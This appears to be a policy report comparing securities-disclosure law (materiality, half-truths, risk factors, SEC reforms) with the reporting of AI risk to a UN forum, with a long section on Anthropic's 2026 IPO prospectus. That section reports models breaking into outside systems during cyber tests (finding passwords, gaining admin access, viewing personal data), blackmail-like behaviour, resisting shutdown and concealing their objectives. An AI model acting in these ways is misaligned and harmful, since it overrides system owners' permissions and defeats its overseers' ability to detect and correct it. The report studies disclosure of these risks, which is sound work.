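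### What makes a fact material

Materiality is the test of whether a fact is important enough that a company must disclose it. The Supreme Court set the American standard in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). An omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would have found it important when choosing how to vote. It must be a fact that would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available, even if it would not have changed the vote. Courts have since applied the same test to decisions about buying and selling shares.

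The case arose from a takeover in which TSC's shareholders were voting on whether to exchange their shares for securities in another company, National. These securities included warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The companies told shareholders that an investment bank considered the offer fair and that it included a "substantial premium" over the market price of TSC's shares. They did not mention that the bank valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, below their market price of $5.25. At the share prices given to shareholders, the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%.

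A lower court had ruled for the shareholders without a trial, using a looser test that covered any fact a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court reversed because the companies had argued that the premium was 14% at the prices when they agreed the deal, so a trial had to settle whether the omission mattered. The justices also worried that a low threshold would make managers fear lawsuits and "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information." Many people now complain that risk factors do the same.

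TSC's shareholders lacked information about the present, but the dangers of AI are mostly things that could happen, so *Basic* is a closer comparison. Executives of Basic, a manufacturer, began discussing a merger with another company in 1976. Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating, and in December 1978 its board accepted an offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares after the first denial sued.

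The Court ruled that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how large it would be, so a small chance of an enormous change can be material, as can a large chance of a moderate one. Basic wanted a clearer rule, under which merger talks would become material only once the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The justices replied that being easier for managers to apply did not justify a rule that ignored what investors would want to know.

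Basic's other arguments resemble ones an AI company might make about an early test result. Basic argued that tentative information could mislead people. The Court endorsed an earlier judge's answer that this treats investors as "nitwits" who cannot understand that a merger might fall through. Basic also argued that negotiations need secrecy. The Court said that the need for secrecy does not affect whether a fact is important, although it may affect whether a company has a duty to disclose it. A forum could separate these questions too, because the hospital result is important however dangerous its details are.

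The test does not specify how large the product of probability and magnitude has to be. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, a commentary on the case, asks whether the threshold is $1 million, $10 million or some other sum. It also warns that hindsight bias may lead a jury that knows a disaster happened to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

### Harm that shareholders don't bear

The reasonable person in this test is an investor, and shareholders have limited liability. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, its shares may become worthless, but the victims cannot normally collect the rest from shareholders.

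Suppose a developer is worth $900 billion and there is a 1% chance that its model will cause $5 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm to the public is $50 billion. Shareholders can lose no more than the $900 billion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $9 billion. A test based on investors' losses therefore reflects at most 18% of the expected harm.

The first row of the table gives this example, and the others change one figure at a time.

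| Company's value | Chance of disaster | Harm to others | Expected public harm | Most shareholders can expect to lose | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 billion | 1% | $5 trillion | $50 billion | $9 billion | 18% |
| $900 billion | 2% | $5 trillion | $100 billion | $18 billion | 18% |
| $900 billion | 1% | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $9 billion | 9% |
| $50 billion | 1% | $5 trillion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | 1% |

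If new tests doubled the estimated damage from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the shareholders' maximum loss would not change, because the smaller amount would already wipe out their investment. A reasonable investor who cared only about the shares could therefore ignore the result, though other governments would want to know about it. The smaller company in the last row could do just as much damage, but its shareholders have much less to lose.

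These percentages are upper limits, because a company might survive the disaster, or most of the victims might live in countries where they could not realistically sue it. But many shareholders have investments across the economy, and a disaster on this scale would hurt those too. They might therefore want to know more about the risk than they would if they owned only that company's shares.

An expected loss of $9 billion is 1% of this company's value, and a risk that could wipe out the company would almost certainly belong among its risk factors, so the calculation doesn't mean that investors would learn 18% of the facts. The weakness is worse for dangers that would seriously harm victims but cost the company little. If the same developer saw a 10% chance that criminals would use its model against a hospital, costing the company $500 million in lawsuits and lost sales, its expected loss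 would be $50 million, or less than 0.01% of its value. Its lawyers could reasonably conclude that the test result was not material, though they would also have to consider the damage to its reputation. Some reporting systems outside the United States avoid this problem with double materiality, which counts harm to others as well as to the company.

### Half-truths and pure omissions

Investors cannot always sue a company for failing to disclose something that a rule requires it to disclose. The Supreme Court limited these suits in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). The case arose from a 2016 decision by the International Maritime Organization, a UN body, to cap the sulfur content of shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil with about 3% sulfur, but did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it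 announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

An investor, Moab, argued that the cap was a known uncertainty that Macquarie should have disclosed under Item 303. The justices did not decide whether Moab was right. They ruled unanimously that breaking Item 303 would not by itself let investors sue under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Investors also need to identify a statement by the company that the omission made misleading.

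Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained the difference between a pure omission and a half-truth with the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents nothing is a pure omission, while telling them only that he had dessert is a half-truth. Similarly, a developer makes a pure omission if it never mentions its cyberattack tests, and tells a half-truth if it announces only the tests its model passed.

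Companies can still face legal action for pure omissions. The SEC can enforce Item 303 itself, and investors can sue under a different law, Section 11 of the Securities Act, if a company leaves a required fact out of the registration statement it files before selling shares to the public. Omitting a required fact is therefore legally riskier in a registration statement than in a quarterly report. The practical effect of the decision is also uncertain. Mann notes in *Justices limit securities liability for omission of material facts* that Macquarie's investors might be able to rewrite their complaint to argue that the omission made the company's other statements misleading.

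An older case shows how the half-truth rule works when the subject is harm to the public. In 1992, International Paper asked its shareholders to reject a proposal about its environmental conduct. It described its environmental record favorably without mentioning that it had pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. A trial judge found that the company had misled its shareholders and ordered it to put the proposal to them again the next year. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the decision in 1993, despite International Paper's argument that shareholders could have found the missing facts elsewhere. A company at a forum could make a similar excuse by telling delegates that it had published the failed test in an appendix to a model card.

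### Risks that have already happened

A risk factor can also be a half-truth. If a company warns that hackers "could" steal its customers' data when they already have, readers may conclude that no theft has occurred. White & Case's *Key Considerations for Updating 2023 Annual Report Risk Factors* (2023) notes that, under the SEC's cybersecurity guidance, companies may need to describe past incidents to put such a warning in context.

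The case most like a failed AI safety test involved Alphabet. In early 2018, its staff found and fixed a software bug that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+, to outside developers. Staff warned in an internal memo that making the bug public would attract regulators, and the company did not disclose it. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet said its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued after *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug that October. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the case go ahead, ruling that the company could have misled investors even though it had fixed the bug. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle.

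Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although the company already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data improperly. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million to settle charges that it had presented a real event as a hypothetical risk. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit also let a shareholder lawsuit proceed, although Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business when it wrote the report. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

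The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, disagreed in 2015 when it rejected a claim against the restaurant company Yum! Brands over food safety in China. The judges reasoned that risk factors warn investors about possible future harm and don't describe what is happening now. Some lawyers now advise companies to state that their risk factors make no representation about whether any of the events have already occurred. If courts accept such disclaimers, readers will be even less able to tell whether a risk that "could" occur already has.

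Under the stricter view, a listed AI developer should not warn that its agents "could" enter other people's systems without permission if it has records of one doing so. The facts still have to be material to investors. Google+ was a minor product, but its bug mattered more than the product did because Alphabet depended on users' trust and was facing close scrutiny over privacy.

### Why companies comply

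These duties work partly because specific people are accountable for the documents. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the board sign a company's registration statement. The two executives also certify that, to their knowledge, each annual and quarterly report contains no false statement or misleading omission about a material fact. They vouch for the financial statements in a related certification, and an executive who willfully gives a false certification can face up to 20 years in prison.

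A chief executive who must sign a 200-page report cannot check everything in it, so many companies have lower-level managers confirm their own sections first. This means someone asks the security team whether anything is missing before the chief executive signs. Executives must also certify that the company has a system for getting important information to them, which makes it harder for them to avoid bad news by not asking for it.

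When a company sells shares to the public, the investment banks that sell them, called underwriters, also check the documents. Section 11 makes the company liable for a material mistake in its registration statement, even an honest one. Underwriters and directors can escape liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what the company wrote, so they have a strong reason to question managers, read contracts and keep a record of doing so. But underwriters earn their fee only if the sale goes ahead, and they look for problems that would matter to buyers. A bank's lawyers would probably ask about a lawsuit over a hospital break-in before asking how the developer designs its cyberattack tests.

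Private lawsuits also push companies to disclose risk. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court called them an "essential tool" for enforcing the law and made them much easier to bring. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to show that they relied on the misleading statement, but few have read it. The Court allowed judges to presume that anyone who trades at the market price relies on public statements, because the price in a well-developed market reflects them. The company can try to disprove this. Without the presumption, thousands of shareholders with small losses could not realistically sue together.

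Executives face less personal financial risk than this suggests. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must show that the company intended to deceive or was reckless, and insurance or the company usually pays the settlement. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies (those who don't work for the company) had paid anything themselves. The risk to their reputations probably influences most directors more than the risk of bankruptcy.

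The rules also encourage companies to warn about more risks than necessary. A 1995 law protects many forecasts from lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them, though it does not cover a company's initial public offering. Lexis Practice Advisor, a guide for lawyers, describes well-drafted risk factors as an important defense. Lawyers have little reason to cut an unnecessary warning, which costs the company almost nothing, when omitting a necessary one could lead to a lawsuit.

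### Do risk factors tell readers anything?

Researchers have compared the text of companies' risk factors with share prices to test whether the disclosures inform investors. The results are mixed, with specific or new information proving the most useful.

Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, studied annual reports from the first years after the SEC made risk factor sections compulsory in 2005. Companies that faced more risk disclosed more risk factors, and they devoted more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Share prices also responded to the disclosures. This is good evidence that the early disclosures were more than legal boilerplate.

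Later work is less encouraging. Bao and Datta (2014), in *Simultaneously Discovering and Quantifying Risk Types from Textual Risk Disclosures*, used software to sort the warnings into 30 types and found that about two-thirds had no significant effect on how risky investors thought a company was. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, found that annual reports grew much longer and more repetitive between 1996 and 2013, and that risk factor sections were one of the main causes.

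Two other studies suggest that specific details and changes in wording are the parts worth reading. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu counted how often companies mentioned specifics such as names, places, dates and amounts of money. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts seemed better able to judge the company's risks. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared each company's reports with its earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording tended to have worse returns over the following months, and changes to risk factors were especially informative. Investors apparently missed the changes when the reports came out, even though anyone could have compared the versions.

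A forum could easily apply both findings by requiring companies to give figures and dates and to mark what they have changed since their last report. Delegates without technical staff would learn more from those changes than from warnings they have already read.

However, these researchers all worked from published text and market data. They could tell whether investors reacted to what a company wrote, but not whether the company had left out something worse. Alphabet's quarterly reports, for example, contained nothing about the Google+ bug for investors to react to. Studies of AI companies' model cards have the same limitation.

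### What the SEC is changing

The SEC expected its 2020 reforms to make risk disclosures shorter and more specific, but they have not fixed the problem. The SEC replaced a requirement to list the "most significant" risk factors with one to list the "material" ones. It also required companies to put generic risks at the end and to add a summary of up to two pages if the section ran past 15 pages. According to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins Highlights State Competition and Disclosure Reform* (2026), many companies kept their long sections and added the summary.

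In January 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins began a full review of Regulation S-K, which includes Items 105 and 303. In a speech that February, he asked whether risk factors exist to inform investors or to shield companies from lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) quotes his complaint that companies have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency." He suggested publishing a list of risks common to most companies, which each company could refer to, or protecting companies that leave out the effects of widely publicized events. Jenkins (2026), who writes for a website for corporate lawyers, doubts that a complete solution exists, because the SEC can protect companies only from claims under securities law.

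Either change could make the remaining risk factors easier to read. But a common list might include a standard paragraph on AI, which a developer could cite instead of describing what its own models had done.

As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have formally proposed changes to Item 105, Item 303 or the cyber rule. It has proposed several others in 2026:

- On May 19 it proposed lighter disclosure requirements for about 81% of public companies, along with a five-year transition for newly listed ones, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026). If the final version covers newly listed companies of any size, a frontier developer could benefit from it.
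- It also proposed in May to let companies report every six months instead of every three. The new half-year form would keep the updates to risk factors and the executives' certifications, as Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* explains, but investors could wait three months longer to see them.
- On May 29 it proposed repealing the climate disclosure rules it had adopted in 2024. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes this as a return to materiality.
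- On November 13 it proposed cutting back what companies disclose about executives' pay, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

An SEC that is repealing special rules for climate risk is unlikely to write new ones for AI. Banking groups also petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the cyber rule, and five trade associations asked again in April 2026, according to Gharia (2026), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. The associations argue that detailed disclosures can give attackers a roadmap, according to one of them, ICBA (2026), which represents community banks. The SEC partly anticipated this objection by letting companies leave out technical details that would interfere with their response to an incident.

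Private lawsuits may also become harder. In September 2025 the SEC stopped objecting when companies going public require shareholders to take their claims to private arbitration instead of court. This requirement could prevent shareholders from suing together, and the public would see much less of the evidence.

### What a forum could borrow

The half-truth rule would be the easiest part to borrow. The UN Dialogue could let companies choose their subjects but expect a complete account of each one. A developer that told delegates about its successful cyberattack tests would then have to mention the failures. Used alone, though, the rule gives companies a reason to say nothing, as *Macquarie* shows. A forum would also need a short list of subjects that every developer had to cover, just as Items 105 and 303 list subjects that companies must disclose to investors.

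A duty to update would cover what a company learns after making a statement. American courts disagree about whether companies have a general duty to update statements that were true when made. The rules for shareholder votes are stricter, and require a company to correct an earlier statement about the same meeting or subject if it has become false or misleading. The UN Dialogue's first two sessions are ten months apart, long enough for a developer to release several models. Under a similar duty, a developer that said in Geneva that its safeguards were effective, then found a way around them in January, would have to tell the co-chairs before the New York session.

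A named signatory could also help, even without the threat of prison. An executive who had to sign a statement that the submission left out no important danger the company knew of would have a reason to ask the testing staff first. The signatory should have access to the internal results, because someone without it, such as the head of government relations, could sign honestly while knowing almost nothing about the dangers.

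A forum that adopted disclosure rules like those in securities law would still lack a class of investors who can sue. A shareholder who sold Alphabet stock can measure the loss from the share price, join thousands of others and hire a lawyer who takes a fee only if they win. If a developer misled Latvia's delegate about its model, Latvia would have no share price to measure its loss by and no obvious court to go to, and it would struggle to show what it would have done differently. The UN also has no equivalent of the SEC, which can demand a company's internal records even when nobody has sued.

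Shareholder lawsuits might sometimes enforce honesty at a forum, though that is not their purpose. Rule 10b-5 can apply to any public statement that investors would reasonably rely on, and the UN streams the Dialogue online. If a listed developer told a half-truth there about a danger that later made its share price fall sharply, its American shareholders could sue. They would recover money only for themselves, not for the delegates the developer had misled, and nobody could sue if the danger had never threatened the share price.

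If a listed company disclosed a serious danger in a closed session, everyone in the room might then hold inside information, and a delegate who sold the company's shares that evening could be breaking the law. The forum would have to forbid participants from trading on what they heard, or have the company publish the main fact at the same time.

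## What did Anthropic's prospectus tell investors about AI risk?

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could endanger humanity, that its own models had broken into other organizations' systems, and that it may become harder to tell whether a model has hidden aims. It described these dangers as risks to its business. It was vaguer about extinction than one of its senior researchers had been the month before.

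The warnings appear in the registration statement for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The prospectus is the part of the statement that buyers receive. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, and it made the full document public on October 26. The company had a stronger legal reason to be complete here than in its voluntary risk reports, because the law is especially strict about omissions from a registration statement.

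### The length of the warnings

The risk factors run to about 69,800 words, or roughly 30% of the filing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). At 250 words a minute, they would take more than four and a half hours to read. Among the technology IPO filings compared in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the second-longest risk section was 50,400 words, from the quantum computer maker Quantinuum, and Meta's was 15,600.

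Much of the prospectus warns of risks that could lose investors money but have little to do with dangerous models. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes warnings about losing key staff, running short of computing power and facing local opposition to data centers. A government official who wanted to know what the models had done would have to pick out a few passages, and would probably learn most from those about events that had already happened.

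### Incidents and weak safeguards

According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

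Anthropic had already published accounts of break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. But in the prospectus, it described them to investors as events that had happened rather than as hypothetical risks, which avoided the kind of half-truth that led to lawsuits against Alphabet and Facebook.

Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented," according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It added that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.

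This last danger is a known risk, because the company has evidence for it, but the sentence about it doesn't specify the models, the tests or how much help the models gave. If the developer whose model can guide a novice into a hospital's network described that risk in as little detail, a health ministry would learn that some model could help attackers, but not how urgently to respond.

### Models that hide their aims

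According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. The company said its ability to measure alignment, meaning how closely a model's behavior matches what its developer intends, "may decline as a result."

The danger is greater because Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A model with hidden aims could therefore undermine the work meant to detect those aims. Anthropic also warned that its models' abilities could advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures.

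These passages come close to disclosing a governance gap, since Anthropic admits that one of its safeguards may be getting weaker. METR's October review had also raised doubts about how well Anthropic would detect misalignment. An investor needs to know only that the problem could hurt the business, but another government would also want to know how often the tests had missed something and whether a different method had caught it.

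### Insurance and lawsuits

Anthropic warned that an AI catastrophe could cause more damage than "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover. Insurers are already pulling back from much smaller AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April news report that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

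The insurance warning may be the most useful one for a finance ministry. If the company and its insurers cannot cover the full cost of a disaster, victims and governments will bear the rest. Anthropic mentioned this because uninsured losses could ruin it, but the shortfall would also leave the public unprotected. Governments could address that gap in advance, for example by requiring developers to set money aside.

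Anthropic also listed its own openness as a risk. Chakravorti quotes the company's warning that its public statements about AI dangers "may be used against us in litigation." The concern is realistic because, if someone sued over a cyberattack, a past warning about that kind of attack would help show that Anthropic knew about the danger. A company that had warned nobody would leave less evidence. Where disclosure is voluntary, this gives lawyers a reason to keep warnings general. A disclosure duty that covered every developer would at least put companies that now say little about risks in the same position as Anthropic.

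### A new warning in November

Anthropic amended the filing at least three times before it sold any shares. The first amendment, on November 2, mainly added third-quarter results, but *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also found new text in the risk factors. In that text, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

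This appears to be the same threshold as in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version of that report left out how close the company thought it was to the threshold, so investors got a clearer warning than readers of the public version did.

It is hard to tell how much securities law contributed to this. A registration statement has to be accurate when the sale goes ahead, so the company's lawyers had a reason to update it. Progress may also have sped up between August and November.

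The new sentence was easy to miss. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covered the amendment's $17 billion in quarterly revenue and $567 million operating loss but did not mention the safety text.

### What the company and its staff said elsewhere

Seven weeks before the filing, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives." Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) used the episode to joke about how the lawyers would word extinction as a risk factor. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right, according to the website The State of AI. But in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's safety record and said it had always been open about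 the risks.

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What the company or its staff said elsewhere | Who reported the other statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns about existential risk | Hubinger: a chance above 10% within the decade | The State of AI |
| Extinction | Same as above | Dario Amodei, the chief executive: a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | Nolan |
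| Alignment | The company's ability to measure it may decline | Hubinger: the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" | The State of AI |
| Autonomous systems | They could cause harm at scale without human involvement | Amodei: within six to twelve months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Ortutay |
| Safeguards | Incomplete, and circumvented in the past | A spokesperson: "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" | City AM |

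Anthropic was more candid with investors about its safeguards than its spokesperson had been with the press. The two statements are compatible, since the best safeguards in an industry can still be incomplete, but only the statement to investors would prompt an official to ask what had gone wrong.

Investors learned less about the risk of extinction than the public did. This is partly justified, because Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and a company with thousands of employees has no single probability to report. No test produced the figure, so extinction isn't a known risk in the way that the break-ins are. But his remark about lacking a plan describes the state of the company's research, and managers can confirm or correct it.

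### Did Anthropic play down the danger?

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it also understated how much it would give up for safety.

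The wording supports him on extinction. The key sentence begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers," which leaves it unclear whether Anthropic shares the concerns. Anthropic may have avoided writing "we believe" partly because of its worry about litigation.

His criticism is weaker for nearer dangers. When Anthropic wrote about weapons, it made "our most capable models" the subject of the sentence and described what they had already done. The company wrote more directly about risks it had evidence for than about those on which it had mainly opinions. That is roughly what a duty to disclose known risks should produce, though it would disappoint readers who want to know what the company's leaders really expect.

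By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core strategy is to use AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will carry out the rest of a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. Investors need this information to judge the competition. Governments could use it too, because it shows that they shouldn't count on a developer to slow down alone.

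### Investors bought the shares anyway

Some people see such a full warning as a sign that the system works. Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that the transparency the United States demands of listed companies is one of the great things about its capital markets, because people can read about the risks and decide whether to take them.

Investors decided to take the risks. Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the IPO price, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). That implies an IPO price of about $83. Shortly before the listing, the company still expected to sell the shares for between $70 and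 $78, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Buyers had a chance to inform themselves, as Mulberry says, but strong demand doesn't show that they considered the extinction warning and found it unconvincing. An investor who believes there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade wouldn't be helped by selling Anthropic and buying a supermarket chain, because the supermarket's shares would be worthless in the same event. The belief therefore gives the investor almost no reason to prefer one company to another. Investors have much more reason to care about a danger that would hurt Anthropic alone, such as a lawsuit over a break-in.

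The securities model therefore works worst for the largest dangers. It can get a company to publish a warning, but it relies on investors to act on it, and in this case they had no useful way to do so. Governments could act, for example by requiring more testing, but the SEC's rules don't make companies disclose what a government would need to know.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Ortutay found that risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing (at most about 15%), compared with 93 of 335 pages (28%) in Anthropic's. Like Anthropic, SpaceX presented harm to other people as a risk to its own business. It warned that people could view some product features as exploitative or harassing, which might lead to lawsuits and drive away advertisers.

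Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes," which implies that SpaceX did not. Some of the difference is because AI is only part of SpaceX's business, which also includes launching rockets. But both companies train frontier models, and both must follow the same rule on disclosing risk factors. If one tells investors that the technology could threaten humanity and the other does not, the rule evidently leaves a lot to each company's judgment. A reader can't tell whether SpaceX thinks the danger is smaller or thinks investors don't need to hear about it.

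OpenAI's prospectus is not available for comparison. The company submitted a confidential draft in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but no public version appears to have followed by early December. SEC rules let a company keep its draft confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so OpenAI could discuss and revise its risk factors with the regulator for months before anyone else reads them.

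If OpenAI does publish a prospectus, a good test will be whether it says the Australian breach happened or only that such a breach "could" happen. OpenAI might argue that a breach of aggregate health statistics is too small to matter to a company of its size, and investors might accept that more readily than Australia would.

### The proposal for a public risk statement

Chakravorti, a business school dean at Tufts University, thinks the main problem with the prospectus is that it covers catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposes that the company file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement," about the harm its products could cause everyone else.

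Chakravorti would start with workers. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned deskilling, which is when people lose an ability because a machine does the work for them. In the new statement, the company would have to explain who checks its AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that shareholders should care too, because Anthropic makes money by making its customers more productive, and some of that gain may be an illusion if customers are skipping the checks.

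The developer of the hospital model, for example, would have to describe the danger to patients even if it expected to lose nothing itself.

The proposal still needs a rule about which harms belong in which company's statement. Chakravorti bases the proposal on a register of 103 AI risks he assembled with the charity Oxfam, and he suggests checking the prospectus against that register for omissions. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who labeled traumatic material. None of these cases involved an Anthropic model. A company could fairly leave them out, or include them to fill space while saying little about its own products. A statement limited to what the company had learned from its own tests, incident records and customers would be shorter and easier to check.

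A frank account of harm to patients would also create the legal exposure that Anthropic already fears, because it would be valuable evidence for any patient who sued. A company would have good reason to keep its statement as general as "Concerns have been raised" unless honest reporting had some protection or a regulator could demand the underlying records.

### What Delaware law requires of Anthropic

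Chakravorti bases his proposal partly on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific purpose in its charter of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

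Delaware's corporation statute also requires a public benefit corporation to send its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information about whether the company met those objectives, and an assessment of its success.

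This is broader than the test in securities law because it covers people who own no shares, but it is much weaker in practice. The board chooses the objectives and the standards, so it could measure research grants and never count break-ins. The law does not require an outside audit or publication, though a company's charter or bylaws can. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts more than its results. If so, they offer too little of what the statute requires, which is facts about success.

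Enforcement depends on shareholders. To sue the directors of a listed company for failing to balance these interests, they must together hold at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first closing price, $2 million was about 20,600 shares, which a small group of investors could afford. But courts give directors a lot of freedom in how they balance the interests.

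Shareholders who wanted a fuller report would also struggle to replace the board, as Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors, so it is better placed than ordinary shareholders to press for a fuller report. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust would see this as its job. He considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

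Being affected by the company's conduct does not give people the right to enforce the directors' duty to consider their interests. If criminals used an Anthropic model to shut down a hospital in Riga, the hospital could sue the company for damages under ordinary law, provided a court would hear the case. But it could not use the Delaware statute to challenge how the directors had weighed its safety unless it owned enough shares.

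## Which other kinds of risk reporting could serve as models?

Two other kinds of reporting cover harm to people who aren't shareholders. Sustainability standards require large companies to report yearly on their effects on society, although only some of these standards cover harm that costs the company nothing. Hazard reporting in the chemical, aviation and nuclear industries is much faster, and in chemicals and aviation it can start before anyone gets hurt. Hazard reporting is the better model for a known risk, but all of these systems would need changes to suit AI.

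### One danger under three corporate standards

Suppose a developer's model can help a novice break into a hospital's network. Nobody has used the model this way yet, and the developer expects that an attack would cost it very little. Whether the developer must disclose the danger in its annual reports depends on the reporting standard it follows.

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which the EU revised in July 2026, use double materiality. A danger counts if it could significantly affect other people or if it could affect the company's finances, and either is enough. Under the text in EFRAG's *2026 Revised ESRS* (2026), published by the body that advises the European Commission on these standards, the developer would take three steps:

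1. It decides whether the danger is a material impact. Potential harm counts as well as actual harm, and the company considers how severe and how likely it is. An attack that shut down an intensive care unit could kill patients, so the danger could qualify even if the company lost nothing.
2. It looks for a standard on the subject. No ESRS standard covers AI specifically, so the company has to design its own disclosure.
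3. It chooses the details. A detail is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence investors or other readers, such as business partners, trade unions and civil society groups. The company generally has to leave out anything immaterial.

The developer would probably have to report the danger, but the report could be late and incomplete. A company only has to use information it can get "without undue cost or effort," so it would not have to run a new test to find out whether its model was dangerous. The company reassesses what is material at each reporting date, so a test result from January 2027 might not appear until 2028, by which time the developer might have replaced the model.

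The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), the legal act behind the revision, also lets companies omit some information if disclosing it would seriously damage their commercial position. It limits reports of human rights incidents to "substantiated" ones. EFRAG's draft of the revision had already removed 61% of the mandatory data points, which it estimated would save companies about a third of their reporting costs over five years.

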